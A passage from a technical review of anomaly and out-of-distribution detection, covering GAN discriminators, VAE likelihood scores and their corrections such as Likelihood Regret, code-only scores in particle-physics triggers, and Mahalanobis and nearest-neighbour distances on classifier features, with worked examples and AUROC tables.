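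Their minimum-likelihood GAN aims to prevent this last stage. The generator minimises

‖E[f_D(x)] − E[f_D(G(z))]‖ − a·KL(p_data ‖ p_gen),

where a is a positive weight. The first term draws the average features of generated images towards those of real ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the generator gives normal images a low density, so subtracting it rewards the generator for avoiding them. Wang and colleagues add a little noise to the generated images to keep the divergence well defined. Because they cannot compute it directly, they train another network to find vectors z whose images lie close to normal images, and the generator then moves those images away.

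On CIFAR-10, where one class at a time was treated as normal, the discriminator of an ordinary GAN had a mean AUROC of 0.647. The minimum-likelihood version had a mean of 0.657, doing better than the ordinary discriminator on seven classes and worse on three. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained discriminators raised the mean to 0.679, or 0.687 if the outputs were first rescaled to a common range. An autoencoder reached 0.615.

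The ordinary discriminator thus performed better than the limiting theory suggests, probably because Wang and colleagues stopped training before the distributions merged. They chose when to stop based on performance on a small holdout set. The set presumably contained anomalies, since AUROC cannot be computed without them, so an engineer with only normal data could not choose the stopping point this way.

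Fence GAN, which Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019) present in *Fence GAN*, trains the generator to surround the normal data. Its generator minimises the average of log|α − D(G(z))|, so it seeks images to which the discriminator gives a chosen output α. Such images could all gather at one spot, so a second term, β divided by the average distance of generated images from their mean, rewards spreading out. The discriminator minimises the average of

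−log D(x) − γ log(1 − D(G(z))),

with γ at most 1, so that errors on real images cost more than errors on generated ones.

The earlier derivation, with the weight γ included, gives an optimal discriminator of p_data/(p_data + γp_gen). Setting this equal to α gives p_gen/p_data = (1 − α)/(αγ). Ngo and colleagues used α = γ = 0.1 for MNIST, so an ideal generator would place its images where generated images are 90 times as dense as real ones. For CIFAR-10 they used α = γ = 0.5, which gives a ratio of only 2. They tuned these settings for each dataset, and there is no obvious way to do this with normal data alone.

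In a two-dimensional test with good settings, the generated points formed a tight ring around the data. With poor settings, they clumped together, stayed too far out or mixed with the data. Completely surrounding image data is much harder. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the boundary of a region in that space has 3,071 dimensions, but a generator with 256 random inputs can cover a surface of at most 256 dimensions. The scores of the generated images also spread over the whole range instead of settling at the intended 0.5.

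Ngo and colleagues still report better results than the earlier GAN detectors on all but one MNIST digit and all but one CIFAR-10 class. Each test treated one class as anomalous and the other nine as normal. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was at least 0.60 for every class. But when ships were the anomalies, the discriminator's average output was 0.521 for ships, compared with 0.505 for normal aeroplanes and 0.795 for normal frogs, so on average it rated aeroplanes as more anomalous than ships.

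### Finite training data and ensembles

Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, object that the argument for an output of 1/2 everywhere assumes a continuous distribution of real data. Actual training uses a finite set of examples x₁, …, x_N, which a continuous generator cannot match exactly. For the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, they prove that the optimum then has the form

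D*(x) = maxᵢ [D*(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖]

wherever the generator has positive density. Training pushes the critic down on generated points, and the limit on its rate of change stops it from falling faster than the distance to the training examples. Points far from all the examples therefore tend to get low values, as an anomaly detector requires.

The proof covers only inputs that the generator can produce. Han and colleagues state that the critic's value on other inputs does not affect the objective. In the two-coordinate example, (0, 50) lies off the generator's line, so the theorem does not apply to it. The limit on the critic's rate of change allows its value there to be up to 50 above or below its value at (0, 0). The point (6, 0) is on the line, so an ideal critic would give it a low value. But the generator produces points that far out so rarely that real training would hardly ever include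 one.

The reply therefore holds best for anomalies that resemble the generator's failed attempts at normal images. Han and colleagues give the example of shirts with asymmetrical sleeves. The results of Haloui and colleagues are consistent with this. Their critic worked in two dimensions, where the generator scattered points around the clusters, but failed on images of digits.

An ensemble trains each discriminator on a wider range of flawed generator outputs. Han and colleagues train three generators, each with its own encoder, and three discriminators. At each step they update one randomly chosen generator-discriminator pair, and at the end they average the anomaly scores of all nine pairs. For most of the detectors they tested, a pair's score is the reconstruction error plus β times the distance in the discriminator's features.

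They applied this to four existing designs. f-AnoGAN trains its encoder after the GAN, and EGBAD trains both together. GANomaly compares an image's code with the code of its reconstruction. Skip-GANomaly adds connections that carry information from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the narrow code. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over ten tests with one anomalous class each, and for OCT, a set of medical scans with three kinds of disease:

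| Design | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, ensemble | OCT, single | OCT, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.611 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.800 |
| EGBAD | 0.462 | 0.538 | 0.610 | 0.705 |
| GANomaly | 0.620 | 0.714 | 0.637 | 0.741 |
| Skip-GANomaly | 0.731 | 0.868 | 0.766 | 0.869 |

The gains are large and consistent on average but less so for individual classes. The ensemble of Skip-GANomaly raised the AUROC for ships from 0.659 to 0.991 but lowered it for frogs from 0.931 to 0.764. Han and colleagues also took many of the single-model CIFAR-10 figures from earlier papers, so implementation differences may account for part of the gain. They report that the ensemble improved GANomaly's average on MNIST by 0.23. However, the single model's results for the ten digits average 0.768, not the printed 0.673, which reduces the improvement to about 0.06.

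In their analysis of the networks' internal vectors, the encoder's codes for normal and anomalous images were mixed together, in both single models and ensembles. In the ensemble's discriminators, however, the features of anomalies were far from those of normal images, while the features of the anomalies' reconstructions looked normal. Giving the feature distance more weight in the score also improved detection. The discriminator receives the original image, so it can detect a difference that the code has discarded. In a single model, the discriminator's features did not separate anomalies from normal images. They also differed between training images and new normal images, which suggests overfitting.

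These comparisons, from 2018 to 2020, tested GANs against one-class support vector machines, isolation forests, autoencoders and other GANs. None of the five teams tested a GAN against a detector that uses features from a large pretrained network, such as the Mahalanobis distance that Rippel and colleagues applied to factory images, so the results don't show that a GAN is a competitive choice today. They are a reason to prefer a GAN's feature distance or closest-match error to its discriminator's raw output, unless the engineer has changed the training as in Fence GAN.

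## Scoring with a variational autoencoder's likelihood and its corrections

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that also defines a probability for every possible input. An engineer who trains one on photographs of undamaged screws can flag any photograph to which it gives a low probability. This probability depends on both the code and the reconstruction, so using it seems to avoid the choice between scoring one or the other. But VAEs often give anomalies a higher probability than normal inputs, and the proposed corrections miss other anomalies.

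### The two terms of the ELBO

The encoder of a VAE maps an input x to a distribution over codes, q(z|x), usually a Gaussian with a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate of the code. The decoder maps a code z to a distribution over inputs, p(x|z). A fixed distribution p(z), called the prior and usually a standard Gaussian, specifies which codes are common. Together, the prior and the decoder define the likelihood of an input,

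p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

For a large network this integral is too hard to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on log p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to x when z comes from the encoder's distribution. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance s², log p(x|z) equals −‖x − h(z)‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, where h(z) is the decoder's mean output, so this term is a reconstruction error with its sign reversed. The KL term depends only on the encoder's output:

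KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

It is zero when the encoder returns the prior itself, and it grows as the means move away from zero.

The negative ELBO thus resembles the weighted sum of code distance and reconstruction error that Denouden and colleagues proposed, with s² setting the weights. Like the reconstruction error, it depends on the input as well as its encoding, so an anomaly that the encoder discards can still lower the ELBO. The limit on encoding-only scores therefore does not explain why the likelihood fails.

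In *Anomaly scores for generative models*, Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019) also combine reconstruction error with the density of the code, since either can fail alone. Their score multiplies the two by a third factor, which accounts for how much the decoder stretches the space around the code. Where the decoder stretches a small range of codes over a large range of images, each image gets a lower density. This addresses anomalies that have nearly normal codes but are still reconstructed well because small changes in the code greatly change the decoder's output.

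### High likelihood for the wrong images

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, trained one VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and another on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10. They used low likelihood as the anomaly score on 1,000 images from each of two datasets. The AUROC was 0.165 for handwritten digits against clothing and 0.161 for house numbers (SVHN) against CIFAR-10. An AUROC of 0.165 means that a random digit had a lower likelihood than a random piece of clothing in about one pair in six.

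Reversing the score would raise the first figure to 0.835, but the reversed detector would miss random noise, which the original score separated perfectly in a larger test.

To compare models, Xiao and colleagues converted likelihoods to bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher likelihoods. Glow is an invertible network that maps an image to a vector of the same length, and PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, so neither has a low-dimensional code.

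| Training data | Test data | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant images | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant images | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
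| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

All three models assign higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing, and to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so compression cannot be the whole cause. Xiao and colleagues note that the gaps between datasets are smaller for the VAE. They suggest that its bottleneck discards some information, while Glow and PixelCNN are trained to model every pixel. The gaps fit this suggestion for CIFAR-10, where house numbers are 0.49 bits below the normal images for the VAE, 1.40 for Glow and 1.18 for PixelCNN. But for Fashion-MNIST, the gap to MNIST is almost the same for all three, at 1.02, 1.15 and 1.17. The bottleneck may explain why some corrections work less well on VAEs, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one training set.

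The likelihood can rank anomalies wrongly even when the model is perfect. Suppose normal images have 1,000 independent pixel values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The log-likelihood is then −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant. Normal images have a squared length of about 1,000, while anomalies whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5 have a squared length of about 250. The anomalies' log-likelihood is therefore higher by about 375. The log-likelihood of normal images has a standard deviation of only about 22, so flagging images with low likelihood gives an AUROC of practically zero.

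The expected difference in log-likelihood between normal data P and anomalies Q, under a model with density p, shows what has gone wrong:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is the entropy. In the example, KL(Q ‖ p) is 318, KL(P ‖ p) is 0, and the entropy of the anomalies is 693 lower than that of the normal images. The total is −375. The model does register that the anomalies come from a different distribution, but their low entropy outweighs this. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) examines this entropy term, and also cites a result by Le Lan and Dinh that likelihood scores are unreliable even with a perfect model, because densities change with the representation of the data. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, loses nothing but can change which of two images has the higher density.

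One remedy is a typicality test, which flags log-likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. It would detect every anomaly in the example. But if half the pixels in the anomalies had variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the anomalies would have the same average log-likelihood as normal images, and the test would detect almost nothing.

The KL term is a further problem for VAEs. *Resultant* (2024) points out that the prior can be broad enough to cover the codes of OOD inputs, which keeps the term small for them, and proposes replacing the prior when computing the score. *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* (2021) instead changes the prior during training, and reports that the ordinary log-likelihood then works well on the usual benchmarks.

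### Likelihood Regret

Xiao and colleagues propose a different score. They first let the trained encoder choose the distribution q(z|x) for a test image and estimate the image's log-likelihood. Keeping the decoder fixed, they then adjust this distribution by gradient steps to maximise the ELBO for that one image, and estimate the log-likelihood again. The score is the improvement,

LR(x) = max_q ELBO(x; q) − ELBO(x; q_enc),

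where q_enc is the encoder's original choice. The encoder has learned to choose good codes for normal images, so there should be little to gain for them, while for an OOD image its choice may be far from the best.

Likelihood Regret's search resembles AnoGAN's search for the closest match, but it scores the improvement rather than the remaining error. One version adjusts all the encoder's parameters for 100 steps, and another adjusts only the means and standard deviations for 300 steps. The decoder has to stay fixed because a network with more freedom can fit any single image. When Xiao and colleagues optimised the decoder too, the AUROC fell to 0.124 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST and 0.195 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

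With the decoder fixed, the AUROC on the two 1,000-image tests rose to 0.999 and 0.876. In their main comparison, which used 5,000 images per dataset, Xiao and colleagues also tested corrections designed for other models. The complexity correction subtracts the length of a losslessly compressed copy of the image from −log p(x), so that simple images don't score as normal just because they are simple. The background ratio subtracts the log-likelihood under a second VAE, trained on randomly perturbed images and meant to capture only the background. The last column uses the sum of code distance and reconstruction error as the score. All figures are AUROCs.

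| Training data | OOD data | Regret, encoder | Regret, code only | Likelihood | Complexity, PNG | Complexity, JPEG2000 | Background ratio | Distance plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.988 | 0.967 | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.553 | 0.924 | 0.877 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.907 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.995 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 1 | 0.785 | 0.995 |
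| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.599 | 0.983 | 0.955 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 0.999 | 1 | 0.943 | 0.923 | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 1 | 0.963 | 1 | 0.453 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 1 | 1 | 0.928 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.792 | 0.027 |
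| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.074 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.807 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.691 | 0.640 | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.315 | 0.632 | 0.527 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.447 | 0.576 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.994 | 0.922 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 1 | 0.983 |
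| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.258 | 1 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

Likelihood Regret is the only method in the table whose AUROC never falls below 0.5. However, the complexity correction does better on house numbers, and Likelihood Regret's AUROC of about 0.7 on scenes and faces is too low for most uses. When Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10, the plain likelihood also did better than Likelihood Regret, with an AUROC of 0.982 against 0.924.

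They attribute the failures of the other corrections to the VAE's narrow range of likelihoods. The CIFAR-10 VAE's negative log-likelihood is only 1.86 bits per dimension higher for noise than for normal images, compared with 5.33 for Glow and 6.60 for PixelCNN. The difference in compressed length between noise and normal images is larger than 1.86 bits per dimension, so subtracting compressed length makes noise look normal. The background ratio needs two models that differ in how well they predict individual pixels, and a VAE's bottleneck smooths such differences out.

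No probability model can encode independent, uniformly random 8-bit values in fewer than 8 bits each on average, so the 5.98 bits for the VAE cannot be correct for the kind of noise Xiao and colleagues describe. The complexity correction fails on Glow as well as on VAEs. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to Glow with the usual pairs reversed, they got an AUROC of 0.633 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.518 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

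The optimisation took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as one careful estimate of the likelihood. This is acceptable for inspecting a few hundred parts, but could be too slow for a fast production line.

### When the regret is zero

Xiao and colleagues do not analyse the linear case, but one can work it out from the ELBO, and it reveals a serious limit. Let the decoder produce a Gaussian with mean Wz and variance s² in every direction, and measure x from the normal mean. For one input x, the ELBO of a code distribution with means μ and standard deviations σ is

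−‖x − Wμ‖²/(2s²) − Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ²/(2s²) − ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²) + constant,

where wⱼ is the length of the j-th column of W. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best choice,

μ* = (WᵀW + s²I)⁻¹Wᵀx and σⱼ*² = s²/(wⱼ² + s²).

The best mean is a linear function of x, and the best standard deviations are the same for every input. A linear encoder can therefore output the best distribution for every input, including anomalies it was not trained on. Once it does, optimisation cannot improve the distribution, so the regret is zero for every anomaly.

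If the encoder outputs some other mean μ, with the best standard deviations, the regret is

(μ − μ*)ᵀ(WᵀW + s²I)(μ − μ*)/(2s²).

This depends only on how far the encoder has misplaced the code. The part of x that the decoder cannot produce adds the same error before and after the optimisation, so that error cancels.

The screws are described by position, brightness and thread depth, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 0.1. A linear VAE at its optimum, with a two-number code and s² = 0.01, reproduces their normal distribution exactly. A screw's log-likelihood is therefore lower than an average screw's by half its squared Mahalanobis distance over all three measurements. The sum of μⱼ² is almost the same as the squared Mahalanobis distance in the PCA encoding.

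| Screw | Loss in log-likelihood | Sum of μⱼ² | Likelihood Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, on average | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 4), damaged thread | 800 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (100, 0, 0), out of position | 50 | 100 | 0 |

The plain likelihood detects both anomalies, while the regret detects neither. So the correction that makes the VAE work on house numbers removes the information that makes detection possible here.

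A linear encoder may still misplace an anomaly by accident. If the thread depth never varied in training, training would not correct the encoder's initial weight on it. With s² still at 0.01, if that weight were 0.01 for the position code, a thread that is off by 4 would shift the code by 0.04 and the regret would be 8, compared with 0 if the weight were zero. A GAN's discriminator has the same kind of accidental sensitivity to directions absent from its training data.

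Part of this argument holds for every VAE. The gap between log p(x) and the ELBO is KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), where p(z|x) is the exact distribution of codes given the input. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, it cancels when one ELBO is subtracted from another, and

LR(x) = KL(q_enc ‖ p(z|x)) − min_q KL(q ‖ p(z|x)).

An anomaly thus has zero regret whenever the encoder already outputs the best distribution for it, however improbable the anomaly is and however badly the decoder reconstructs it. With a non-linear decoder, a single encoder no longer necessarily does this for all inputs, because the best code is usually a complicated function of the input. Training an encoder only on clothing does not ensure that it computes this function correctly for digits. The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that their encoders misplaced the codes of most OOD images.

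The score therefore works best for anomalies that the decoder could reconstruct better from a different code than the one the encoder chose. If the decoder cannot reproduce a crack from any code, changing the code does not improve the crack's reconstruction, and the regret can stay low. The analysis also implies that a more accurate encoder could make detection worse. When Xiao and colleagues quadrupled the number of channels in the network, the AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.790. They attribute the drop to overfitting, which raises the regret of new normal images, so the experiment does not settle whether a more accurate encoder makes detection worse.

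### Correcting for brightness and contrast

Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, trace part of the problem to the decoder's distribution. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the decoder uses the Bernoulli formula, in which a pixel x with reconstruction x̂ contributes

x log x̂ + (1 − x) log(1 − x̂).

If the reconstruction is perfect, a black or white pixel contributes 0 to the log-likelihood and a mid-grey pixel contributes log 0.5, about −0.69. A uniformly mid-grey image of 32 × 32 pixels therefore gets a log-likelihood about 710 lower than a black one, even though the decoder reproduces both exactly. Images of digits on a black background get higher likelihoods for the same reason.

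The correction subtracts the value that the same image would get from a perfect reconstruction:

log p_c(x) = log p(x) − log p(x; λ*),

where λ* are the decoder outputs that reproduce x exactly. For the Bernoulli formula, each pixel then contributes at most 0, and reaches 0 only when x̂ = x. Chauhan and colleagues mostly use a version for continuous pixel values, which works in the same way but requires a numerical search for λ*. They also handle decoders that give a separate probability to each of the 256 pixel values. These should have no such bias in theory, but in practice they are more confident about black and white than about grey. For each pixel value, Chauhan and colleagues average the probability that the decoder gives to the correct value in training images, and use the logarithms as the correction.

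For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance s², the subtracted term is −(n/2) log(2πs²), where n is the number of pixel values. This term is the same for every image of the same size, so subtracting it changes neither the ranking nor the AUROC. The reconstruction term still misses anomalies that the VAE reconstructs well, because a perfect reconstruction gets the highest possible value whatever the image contains. Only the KL term can then flag the image, and its sum over 20 code numbers may be small compared with errors summed over thousands of pixel values.

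The correction alone was not enough for natural images, because the VAEs also gave different likelihoods to images of different contrast. Chauhan and colleagues therefore stretch the contrast of every image before training and testing. They subtract the 5th percentile of the image's pixel values from each value, divide by the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, and clip the result to between 0 and 1.

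With both steps, the AUROC for digits against Fashion-MNIST became perfect. For a VAE trained on faces, it rose from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88 across the OOD datasets other than noise. Computing the score took a single pass through the network and was 50 to 100 times faster than Likelihood Regret. Changing the code length from 20 to 100 numbers made little difference. Training on images with artificially varied brightness and contrast did not help, so the VAE apparently did not learn from examples to ignore these differences.

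Contrast stretching is itself an encoder that discards information. If a lighting fault multiplies every pixel value by 0.6 and adds 0.1, the two percentiles change in the same way and the stretched image is unchanged, so no score computed from it can detect the fault. This helps when lighting changes are irrelevant, but not when the defect is a faded surface.

For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC remained between 0.37 and 0.66, again excluding noise. Training on a single CIFAR-10 class instead of all ten raised the average AUROC by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it stayed below that of the other datasets. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that VAEs suit images in which the parts of an object always appear in the same place, since the decoder has to reconstruct each pixel at its exact position. In support of this, shifting traffic signs by up to 10 pixels, flipping faces upside down or rotating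 cars by 90 degrees lowered the likelihood of normal images under the VAEs trained on those datasets. The method may therefore suit screws held in a fixture better than screws lying loose in a tray.

Chauhan and colleagues also warn against judging a correction by one difficult pair of datasets. The complexity correction did well when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and SVHN the anomalies, but poorly when the two were reversed.

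### Particle physics and scores from the code alone

An engineer with no example anomalies might choose the VAE that fits normal data best. In *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics*, Fraser, Homiller and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on simulated particle jets. They trained VAEs on about 550,000 images of ordinary jets and treated jets from top quarks and W bosons as anomalies. Their training loss was (1 − β) times the reconstruction error plus β times the KL term.

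The best AUROC from the VAE scores was 0.84 for top jets and 0.65 for W jets, while supervised classifiers reached 0.94 and 0.96. The images therefore contained enough information to recognise W jets, but the VAE scores captured little of it. The networks with the lowest loss on normal jets were consistently the worst detectors, and the value of β with the lowest loss was not the best for either anomaly. Choosing β to suit W jets produced the networks that were worst at detecting top jets.

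The measure of reconstruction error also mattered. Squared error treats a particle that moves by one pixel much like one that moves across the whole image, so Fraser and colleagues also tried a Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the energy moved. On the best network, using this distance for the anomaly score left the AUROC for top jets at 0.84 but lowered it for W jets from 0.65 to 0.52. Adding the KL term to the squared error barely changed the results, probably because the selected values of β were between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

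Some anomaly detectors at the Large Hadron Collider now use only the code, because the first stage of filtering has about a microsecond to process each collision and leaving out the decoder halves the network. AXOL1TL, a filter at the CMS experiment, scores a collision by the sum of μⱼ². This score uses only the encoding, so it cannot detect anomalies that the encoder discards, such as the damaged thread.

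Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection*, compared such code-only scores with reconstruction error and the full loss. They trained 14 network designs on jet images with each of three kinds of preprocessing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the code-only scores often detected many more anomalies than the full VAE, although their AUROC was often lower. Detection at a low false-positive rate matters more than AUROC for a filter that can keep only a tiny share of collisions. But the performance of the code-only scores varied more between designs, and which scores worked depended on the preprocessing. A score based on σⱼ did well when the pixel values were divided by a constant and very poorly when they were on a logarithmic scale.

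Cohen and colleagues also trained smaller networks to predict the anomaly score directly from the input. The smallest network was much worse than the original score at detecting W jets but better at detecting top jets. This difference was not visible in the combined results for all anomalies.

### Likelihood-based detection since 2025

Recent work has not settled whether likelihood is worth correcting. Li and colleagues argue that it is the wrong quantity, because a better density model can be a worse detector. When they gradually replaced the covariance in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, the fit to normal data worsened but OOD detection steadily improved. Rippel and colleagues had found that the full covariance worked much better on factory images, so the effect depends on the data. Li and colleagues also report that a diffusion transformer, a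 far more capable generative model than a VAE, can fail badly at OOD detection.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) defends the likelihood as an anomaly score. It uses the decomposition into divergences and entropies to argue that raising the entropy of OOD inputs should make their likelihoods fall below those of normal data. Experiments on ten pairs of datasets, including pairs on which the likelihood is known to fail, support this for normalising flows, the family of invertible models that includes Glow.

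Older corrections also remain in use. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes plain likelihood, typicality, and density-of-states estimation in a benchmark on recordings of brain activity. Density-of-states estimation checks whether several statistics of an input are common among normal inputs. For a flow, these statistics are the log-likelihood, the log-probability of the vector to which the flow maps the input, and a term for how much the flow stretches space around the input.

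*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) keeps the flow but replaces the likelihood with a goodness-of-fit test. The flow maps normal images to vectors whose coordinates should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the test checks whether a new image's coordinates do too. In the example with 1,000 pixel values, a vector of zeros has the highest possible density but fails such a test. The flow is invertible and its vector is as long as the input, so the mapping discards no information. A test can still fail to detect a difference that leaves the distribution of the coordinates unchanged, such as a change in their order.

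*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most corrections, including Likelihood Regret, for reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a probabilistic circuit, which builds a complicated distribution from sums and products of simple ones, and keeps the likelihood at every node instead of only the final value. Because the method compares batches of inputs, it could show that a machine has started producing faulty screws, but not which screws are faulty.

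## Scoring with the features of classifiers and pretrained vision models

An engineer can avoid training a decoder or a generator by using an image classifier as the encoder. The engineer removes the classifier's last layer, runs photographs of undamaged screws through the rest of the network, and stores the resulting feature vectors. The anomaly score of a new photograph is the distance from its feature vector to the stored ones.

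If the normal data have several classes, such as wood screws and machine screws, the usual form of the squared Mahalanobis distance is

s(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where z is the new encoding, μ_c is the mean encoding of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the normal encodings around their own class means. Measuring from the nearest class mean avoids low scores for inputs that lie between two classes. The main alternative is the K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) distance, which runs from z to the K-th closest normal encoding. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but the engineer has to keep the normal encodings in memory.

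Both scores are encoding-only, and a classifier need not keep information that doesn't help separate its classes. For example, a network can distinguish wood screws from machine screws by their tips without representing rust. How much real classifiers discard is an empirical question.

### Lost information and poor weighting

Li and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. They also tested four classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), and two were vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The OOD inputs came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures (close-ups of patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of wildlife).

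For each network and OOD dataset, they computed three AUROCs. M is that of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. M* is the best result after reducing the features to 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components, computed from normal and OOD features together. O is the AUROC of an oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled normal and OOD features and tested on new ones. The shortfall of the ordinary distance then splits into three parts:

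1 − M = (1 − O) + (M* − M) + (O − M*).

Li and colleagues attribute 1 − O to indistinguishable features and M* − M to irrelevant ones, and the last term is the remainder. The oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets from normal images. But choosing components with knowledge of the OOD data gained an average of over 10 percentage points across the networks, and for the two transformers this gain closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. A good part of the error in these networks therefore came from outweighed anomalies.

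Irrelevant features make anomalies harder to detect even when the Mahalanobis distance scales every direction correctly. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and an anomaly shifts 32 of them by a total squared distance of 40. Scoring with only those 32 features gives an AUROC of about 0.99. With 384 features, the length of ViT-S/16's encoding, the AUROC falls to about 0.83, and with 2,048, the length of ResNet-50's, it falls to about 0.67. The anomaly doesn't shift the additional features, but their normal variation adds noise to the distance.

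An engineer with only normal data doesn't know which 32 features to keep. Some methods are meant to approximate this choice. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, and ViM combines the features with the classifier's outputs. Both improved detection on the ResNets, but Li and colleagues found that they improved it negligibly or made it worse on the transformers.

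The term 1 − O measures only what a linear boundary fails to separate. In the earlier example of normal codes clustered around −5 and +5, a linear oracle would have an AUROC of about 0.5 for anomalies near 0, even though the distance to the nearest cluster mean detects them. The results also depend on the test data. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 20% of Textures overlaps with the ImageNet classes, so a detector that accepts those images as normal is arguably right.

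Larger networks lose less information, but the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% for the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, a very large transformer trained on internet-scale data without class labels. Some apparent gains from pretraining may also reflect overlap with the test data. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on that collection had a much higher AUROC but little change in accuracy on normal images. This increase is little evidence of how well such networks would detect a defect that no pretraining set contains.

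### Scores from the classifier's output

The last layer of a classifier multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to produce one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Many detectors use only the logits or probabilities, and the simplest one flags an input when its highest softmax probability is low.

A classifier's outputs cannot contain more information than its features, and often contain much less. ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any logit.

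The highest probability also measures uncertainty about the class, which is different from being OOD. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. Conversely, a normal image that contains several objects can be mistaken for OOD because the network gives no single label a high probability. Output-based scores separated such images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. When the threshold on the highest probability was set to accept 95% of normal images, it also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

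Training with example anomalies helps mostly with anomalies that resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, which contained images of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither of the first two classes, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains the network to make uncertain predictions on a set of outliers. This improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but made the classifier more than 10% less accurate on images of its own classes that were altered or came from a different source.

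### When all the normal data come from one domain

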